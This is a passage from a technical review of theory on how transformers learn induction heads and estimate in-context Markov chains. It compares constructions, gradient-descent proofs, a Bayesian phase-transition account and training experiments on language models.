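Trained three-layer transformers performed as well as the construction, whether they concatenated their layers' outputs or added them as usual. The attention patterns in the first and third layers were almost the same as in the construction. Those in the second layer differed somewhat, which makes sense because there are many ways to divide up the positions without overlap. In a separate test with lags 1 to 3, ordinary two-layer transformers failed with every combination of heads tried, and using more than three layers brought no improvement. These results suggest that the task needs three layers, but they don't prove that two can't do it.

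Trained models with a single head in the second layer did better than the single-head construction. They apparently superimpose scores from many positions in a way that D'Angelo and colleagues could not interpret. So even when a model's attention patterns closely match the construction's, the construction may not describe everything the model does.

The first layer's position block in these models still encodes a structure common to all sequences, but that structure is only a list of possible lags. To find out which graph generated a particular sequence, one has to run the model on it and look at the third layer's attention.

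### Weights over several lags

D'Angelo and Flammarion allow the parent to change within a sequence. Each token first picks a lag $g$ between 1 and $m$, with probability $\lambda_g$, and then depends on the token $g$ steps back through a fixed transition matrix. (These $\lambda_g$ are mixture weights, unrelated to the eigenvalue $\lambda$.) The choices are hidden, and the mixture weights are new for each sequence. The probability of the next token is

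$$P(s_{t} \mid s_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{g=1}^{m} \lambda_g\, \pi(s_t \mid s_{t-g}) .$$

With five tokens and four lags, this model has 23 free parameters, compared with 2,500 for a general chain of order four.

The best prediction uses the average of $\lambda$ over everything it could be, given the context. This has no simple formula, so D'Angelo and Flammarion consider an approximation by mirror descent, an optimisation method suited to weights that must stay positive and sum to 1. Instead of adding the gradient to the weights, it multiplies each weight by the exponential of its gradient times a step size $\eta$, and then rescales them all. Starting from equal weights, the gradient of the log-likelihood for lag $g$ is $m$ times the sum of that lag's scores $\tilde p_{i,g}$, so one step gives

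$$\hat\lambda_g = \frac{\exp\left(\eta\, m \sum_i \tilde p_{i,g}\right)}{\sum_h \exp\left(\eta\, m \sum_i \tilde p_{i,h}\right)} .$$

This is a softmax of summed scores, which attention can compute. The three-layer construction again scores the lags, averages the scores and applies a softmax. It needs only one head per layer because this version of the disentangled transformer appends slots for distance, which keep the lags separate.

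The paper proves that for $\eta = 1/(m+1)$ and weak evidence, one step of mirror descent agrees with the ideal estimate to first order. For example, suppose each token in the sequence A B A B A A B has its own lag, either 1 or 2, and all mixtures of the two lags are equally likely in advance. The ideal estimate of the weight on lag 2 is then 0.66, and one step gives 0.69. Repeating the steps until they converge would give the maximum-likelihood value, 0.92, which is much too confident for seven tokens.

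On longer sequences, a single step is less accurate than the ideal estimate, and a few more steps help. D'Angelo and Flammarion trained three-layer transformers, both disentangled and ordinary, on sequences of 64 to 1,984 tokens. These models matched the accuracy of one step, and the first layer's attention matrix came close to the true transition matrix. Five-layer disentangled models performed about as well as two steps. The paper compares only accuracy here and does not present the result as evidence that the deeper models carry out two steps.

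The training setup favoured the construction. The loss was the squared error at only the last position, rather than the usual cross-entropy at every position. D'Angelo and Flammarion explain that the construction outputs probabilities directly, which a final softmax would distort, and that it has a single step size, while different positions would need different ones. The experiments therefore show that training can find this solution in conditions chosen to suit it, but they are weaker evidence about models trained in the usual way.

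### Which results concern training

Cheng and colleagues point out that training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. Of the results compared here, only the single-parent theorem comes with a proof that gradient descent reaches the solution, and the proof applies to the reduced model with stage-wise training.

| Work | Stored in the weights | Inferred from the context | Evidence that training finds it |
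|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues, one parent | graph | transition matrix | proof and experiments |
| Nichani and colleagues, several parents | graph, divided among heads | transition probabilities | experiments |
| D'Angelo and colleagues | transition matrix, possible lags | the lag | experiments |
| D'Angelo and Flammarion | transition matrix, range of lags | weights over lags | experiments |

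The theorems in the last two works cover what the constructed weights compute and how good the resulting estimates are, but not whether gradient descent finds those weights. Theorem 1 doesn't settle that question, even for sequences that all have the same lag, because if the transition matrix never changes, the constant-mean assumption forces all its entries to equal $1/S$. The tokens are then independent, which violates the non-degeneracy assumption.

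## Whether the results carry over to ordinary transformers

Theorem 1 is about a disentangled transformer, which concatenates its layers' outputs. Every ordinary attention-only transformer has a disentangled equivalent, but gradient descent can update two models differently even when they compute the same function. The following calculation, which is not in Nichani and colleagues' paper, uses the matrices from the equivalence proof to find how much the updates differ.

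### One gradient step in each model

In an ordinary transformer, position $i$ starts with the vector $Z\tilde h_i$, where $\tilde h_i$ is the concatenated one-hot vector and $Z = [E, P]$ contains the token and position embeddings. Suppose $Z$ is fixed and the first layer's query and key matrices are merged into one trainable matrix $M$. The equivalent attention matrix for the concatenated vectors is $\tilde A = Z^\top M Z$. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $\tilde A$, which a disentangled transformer would follow.

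If $M$ changes by $\Delta M$, then $\tilde A$ changes by $Z^\top \Delta M Z$. To first order, the loss changes by

$$\langle G,\; Z^\top \Delta M\, Z\rangle = \langle Z G Z^\top,\; \Delta M\rangle ,$$

where the brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. The gradient for $M$ is therefore $ZGZ^\top$. With learning rate $\eta$, one step changes the wide matrix as follows:

$$\text{ordinary: } \Delta \tilde A = -\eta\,(Z^\top Z)\, G\, (Z^\top Z), \qquad \text{disentangled: } \Delta \tilde A = -\eta\, G .$$

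The entries of $Z^\top Z$ are the inner products between embeddings. The two steps agree for every $G$ only if $Z^\top Z$ is the identity matrix, so the embeddings must be orthonormal, which requires a width of at least $S + T$. If the embeddings are orthogonal but share some other length, the two steps differ only in learning rate.

For example, if the gradient's only nonzero entry is $-1$, in row $i$ and column $j$, a gradient step in the disentangled transformer raises the score $\tilde A_{ij}$ by $\eta$ and changes no other entry. In the ordinary transformer, if all embeddings have length 1 and inner products of 0.18 with each other, $\tilde A_{ij}$ also rises by $\eta$. But the other entries in row $i$ and column $j$ rise by $0.18\eta$, and all the remaining entries rise by $0.03\eta$.

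The ordinary step still reduces the loss, by about $\eta\,\|ZGZ^\top\|^2$. If the embeddings are linearly independent, this reduction is zero only when $G$ is zero, so training this layer can stall only where the disentangled transformer would. If the width is below $S+T$, the embeddings cannot all be linearly independent, and $ZGZ^\top$ can be zero even when $G$ is not.

The second layer adds a further difference. Its wide matrix is $\tilde A_2 = Z_1^\top M_2 Z_1$, where $Z_1 = [Z, VZ]$ contains the first head's value matrix $V$. When $V$ trains as well, $Z_1$ changes, and to first order

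$$\Delta \tilde A_2 = -\eta\,(Z_1^\top Z_1)\, G_2\, (Z_1^\top Z_1) + \Delta Z_1^\top M_2 Z_1 + Z_1^\top M_2\, \Delta Z_1 .$$

The last two terms have no counterpart in the disentangled transformer. The induction block is $E^\top M_2 V E$, so training can strengthen the match between the current token and the copied ones by changing what the first head writes, even if $M_2$ stays the same.

Replacing the block with a product $b = mv$, where $m$ stands for the match and $v$ for the copying, shows how this affects training speed. Suppose the loss falls at a constant rate $g$ per unit of $b$. If the model trains $b$ directly, $b$ rises steadily from 0.01 to 1 in a time of $0.99/g$. If $m$ and $v$ both start at 0.1 and train separately, $b$ grows exponentially and takes $2.3/g$ to reach 1. Halfway through that time, it has only reached 0.1. Concatenation therefore removes one source of plateaus,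 which agrees with the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues.

Separate query and key matrices have a similar effect, since the growth of each is proportional to the other.

### An additive model that meets the conditions

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) study transformers that add their layers' outputs. They assume orthonormal embeddings, a merged query–key matrix, and fixed value matrices that send each head's output to its own subspace. These are the conditions the calculation above requires. $Z_1^\top Z_1$ is then the identity and $\Delta Z_1$ is zero, so the attention matrices take the same steps as in a disentangled transformer. The obstacle is therefore overlap, which these assumptions rule out, rather than addition itself.

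Their theorem covers tasks in which tokens are interchangeable, apart from fixed associations between pairs, and relevant passages appear at random positions. If the weights start in a certain low-dimensional set, the population gradient keeps them there. For two layers with one head each, the set has 28 dimensions, each with a simple meaning such as "attend to the previous position". In an experiment, nearly all the learning took place along four of them. Three make up the induction head: the previous-token attention, the match and the readout. The fourth stores each token's usual partner in the weights. A model restricted to these four dimensions learned in much the same way.

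The theorem doesn't show that training reaches an induction head, or that weights starting outside the set move towards it, although such weights did move towards it in the experiments. The paper only sketches an extension to trainable value matrices.

The fourth dimension is important for language, where many word pairs are the same in every document. Nichani and colleagues exclude it by drawing a new transition matrix for each sequence. Musat and colleagues work out what happens when a model can memorise some pairs, a question that Muşat and colleagues had suggested for future work in 2025. Let $f_r$ be the fraction of queries with rare tokens, which the model cannot memorise, and $f_v$ the probability that a common token's usual partner is the wrong answer. Once the model has memorised the usual partners, the gradient for the induction head shrinks by a factor of about

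$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\, f_v .$$

If both are 10%, the factor is 0.19. Memorising was also the easier solution to find, so in this experiment it came first and delayed the induction head.

An induction head in a three-layer model can use any two of the layers. Which two it used depended on the initial weights. The circuit in layers one and two seemed to form only if one of the other two circuits was strong at initialization, apparently because that circuit suppressed the third.

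### Random embeddings and feed-forward layers

Nichani and colleagues trained one ordinary transformer, which meets few of these conditions, on their own task. It has two attention layers with one head each and a feed-forward layer between them, and it adds the attention outputs to the residual stream. Its embeddings for the 10 tokens and 20 positions are fixed random vectors of width 30. The first layer's attention, averaged over 1,024 sequences, was close to the causal graph, both for Markov chains and for other graphs.

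This is encouraging because such embeddings are far from orthonormal. Two of them typically have an inner product of about 0.18 in absolute value, and their squared lengths typically differ from 1 by about 0.26. But the width of 30 equals $S + T$, and thirty random vectors in 30 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so the first layer can still produce any pattern of scores that the disentangled transformer can. A width of 15 would have been a more demanding test. Language models have far more tokens than dimensions. For example, the smallest model that Aoyama and colleagues train has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 768.

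The evidence is also only visual. The average attention of 0.837 to the parent, reported earlier, comes from disentangled transformers. For the ordinary transformer, the paper shows only heat maps of the first layer. An average over sequences can hide attention that depends on the tokens.

On a random graph, positions without a parent (roots) attended to the first token instead of spreading their attention evenly. Nichani and colleagues call this peculiar and don't explain it. Overlapping embeddings could be part of the reason. A root's attention scores barely change in the disentangled transformer, but when embeddings overlap, the gradients from every other position change them too. This would explain why roots stop attending evenly. It wouldn't explain why they all attend to the first token, because the inner products between embeddings are negative as often as positive.

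D'Angelo and colleagues' three-layer models, which learned similar attention patterns with added and concatenated outputs, are a second favourable case.

### A gradient-descent theorem without concatenation

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (Ekbote, Makkuva and colleagues, 2025) uses a more realistic architecture that adds its layers' outputs, uses relative positions, and includes feed-forward layers and layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position. The paper proves that two layers with one head each can count what followed earlier occurrences of the last $k$ tokens, for any $k$. Nichani and colleagues' construction needs $k$ heads in the first layer, and the best previous construction with single heads needed three layers.

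The trick is to pack several tokens into one weighted average. At position $n$, the first head computes

$$v_n = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 3^i\, e_{x_{n-i}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 3^i} ,$$

where $x_{n-i}$ is the token $i$ steps back. The oldest token always has more than two thirds of the weight, so the feed-forward layer can identify it with a threshold. It then removes this token and adds the current one, which gives a vector $u_n$ that encodes the last $k$ tokens up to and including position $n$. The second layer compares $u_T$ at the end of the sequence with $v_n$ at each position, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 only if the two contexts are the same.

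Using one head has a drawback, which appears when $k = 2$. For a sequence ending in A B, the table compares the cosine with the number of matches in Nichani and colleagues' construction.

| Tokens before position $n$ | Cosine, one head | Matches, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| A B | 1 | 2 |
| A A | 0.95 | 1 |
| B A | 0.60 | 0 |
| B B | 0.32 | 1 |

For positions after A B to get $e^5$ times as much attention as positions after A A, the two-head model needs a second-layer strength of 5 and the one-head model needs about 97. With $k = 3$, the one-head model needs a strength of about 1,450 to get the same ratio over the closest wrong context. Unlike the two-head model, the one-head model at moderate strength also gives more attention to positions after B A, where neither token is in the right place, than to positions after B B, where the second token is.

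Even so, training can produce something like this solution. Ekbote and colleagues trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on chains of order three. The first layer's head attended to the last three tokens, with the most weight on the oldest, as in the construction.

Their theorem about gradient descent covers only ordinary Markov chains, and for that they simplify the model a great deal. The trainable weights are one number $p_i$ for each distance $i$ in the first layer and one number $a_2$ for the strength of the second:

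$$v_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \frac{e^{p_i}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n} e^{p_j}}\; e_{x_{n-i}}, \qquad f = \sum_{n} \frac{e^{a_2 \langle v_n,\, e_{x_T}\rangle}}{\sum_{m} e^{a_2 \langle v_m,\, e_{x_T}\rangle}}\; e_{x_n} .$$

All other weights are fixed at suitable values, and the feed-forward layer works perfectly from the start. Training has two stages, first the $p_i$ and then $a_2$. The model has no layer normalisation in the first stage and regains it in the second. If the sequence is long enough, and the transition probabilities satisfy conditions like those of Theorem 1, some choice of learning rates and step counts gives

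$$L(\hat\theta) - L^* \lesssim \frac{\log(T+1)}{(T+1)^{c\gamma}} .$$

The full model of Ekbote and colleagues is, as they say, fundamentally different from the disentangled transformer. But setting $A^{(1)}_{n,n-i} = p_i$ and $A^{(2)} = a_2 I$ in the formulas above gives the reduced model from Theorem 1, except with one weight per distance instead of one per pair of positions. The fixed weights keep the copied tokens separate from the original ones, so no gradient passes through overlapping parts of the residual stream. Their theorem therefore provides little evidence about the effects of addition. Its bound has the same form as the one in Theorem 1, with the same very slow decay.

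The result does add weight sharing. The trained model applies one rule, "copy the previous token", at every position instead of using a table with a row for each position. Sharing should also speed up the first stage, because the gradient for $p_1$ is the sum of the gradients at all positions. By the approximation in Lemma 3, for a chain of 1,000 tokens the first step on $p_1$ is several thousand times as large as the first step on the last position's own weight.

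### A Bayesian account of the copying head

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) give a rival explanation for the abrupt appearance of previous-token heads, without tracking the weights through gradient descent. They consider a single attention layer that must output, at each position, the token before it. They assume a random prior over the weights and calculate whether uniform attention or attention to the previous token is more probable after the model has seen $P$ training sequences.

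With little data, uniform attention is more probable. As the number of training sequences $P$ grows, a second peak in the probability forms near the copying pattern. In the paper's example, the two peaks are equally high at about 300 sequences, and beyond that the most probable pattern jumps from uniform attention to copying. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, like water freezing. If the layer uses linear attention instead of the softmax, the copying pattern emerges gradually. This difference appeared both when sampling from the distribution and in ordinary training with the Adam optimiser.

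Some of the simplifications in Theorem 1 seem harmless in the infinite-width analysis by Lavie and colleagues. They add the position embeddings to the token embeddings rather than concatenating them, but the random vectors become orthogonal at infinite width. They also merge the query and key matrices, and show that keeping them separate would give the same prior over attention patterns if the width is much larger than the sequence length, though the split does matter for gradient descent.

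Lavie and colleagues predict a jump as the amount of data increases, whether or not an optimiser finds the resulting solution. Nichani and colleagues use the population loss, which corresponds to unlimited data, so any sudden change in their theory must come from the course of training. When a language model reads each document only once, training steps and data increase together, so we can't tell the two explanations apart by when a head appears. Lavie and colleagues also point out that bounds on training time can't distinguish a true transition from a change that is merely fast.

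However, their task trains the first layer to copy directly, because the label at each position is the previous token. In an induction task, the first layer gets a training signal for copying only through the second layer. The Bayesian theory of a single layer therefore leaves out the dependence between layers that Theorem 1 addresses.

### Evidence from language models

Language models offer a test of how the timing depends on the training setup. Aoyama and colleagues fit the number of training steps before induction heads begin to form with

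$$U = e^{13.26}\, B^{-0.37}\, C^{-0.62},$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences per step and $C$ their length. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps. Doubling the length reduces the number of steps by 35%.

This may differ from the theory, where the number of steps in stage one of Algorithm 1 grows at least like $T^2$ for a given learning rate, because the proof counts only the prediction at the end of each sequence. A language model predicts every token, so longer sequences provide more predictions per step. Aoyama and colleagues add that longer texts contain more repeated word pairs, though the right pair is also harder to find. Doubling the length delays the heads by about 30% when training is measured in tokens instead of steps. The proof has no dependence on $B$ because it uses the population loss, which has no sampling noise.

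In a second experiment, which is closer to the mathematics, Aoyama and colleagues generated text from natural word-pair statistics and controlled two quantities. Frequency is how often a token A recurs after an earlier A B, and reliability is how often B then follows again. For equally common tokens, the parent's $g$ in Nichani and colleagues' proof is the reliability divided by the probability of B by chance, minus 1. In the two-token example, this gives $0.68/0.5 - 1 = 0.36$. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the probability of B by chance is negligible, so the initial signal should be roughly proportional to frequency times reliability.

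The results don't fit this. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, but not at a frequency of 30% and a reliability of 10%, although the number of repeated pairs is the same. At 10% reliability, they never formed at any frequency. One possible reason is that the experiment measured the heads' strength at the end of training, and when copying is wrong nine times out of ten, a strong head would help even a perfectly trained model very little. Another is that these models could memorise common pairs.

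Induction heads also failed to form when the underlying text consisted of independent tokens, even with both quantities at 90%. Although this resembles the theory's non-degeneracy condition, the theory would still predict an induction head, because the repetitions make each token informative about the next within a sequence. Some of these models did show partial induction behaviour on other measures, so the conflict may come from how induction heads were measured.

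Changing the training data gives causal evidence. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each training sample contributes to a given head in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then retrained the models with the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, either removed or repeated. Removing these samples delayed the formation of both previous-token heads and induction heads, and repeating them sped it up. Removing or repeating random samples had little effect. The most influential samples included XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg".

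Repetitive text speeds up the formation of induction heads, as the gradient formulas would suggest, since such text contains many examples of the same transition. The influential samples were also spread evenly over training, although the heads formed suddenly. Induction heads kept developing even when Chen, Luo and Pan excluded 95% of the samples in the critical period. So the sudden change doesn't require a sudden change in the data. This fits a circuit whose parts reinforce each other, and it would also fit the Bayesian threshold.

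Language models usually contain several previous-token heads and several induction heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes a small model in which two of each work together. Chen, Luo and Pan found that samples chosen for one induction head also affected the others. The heads therefore seem to respond to much the same signal, but this doesn't explain how they come to divide the work.

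Neither study of language models tests the central claim of the proof, that the first layer's gradient is proportional to the strength of the second layer's match. Chen, Luo and Pan calculate influence scores that count only a sample's direct effect on a head, and leave its indirect effects through earlier heads to future work. A more direct test would fix the second layer's match at several strengths early in training and measure how fast the previous-token head grows at each strength.
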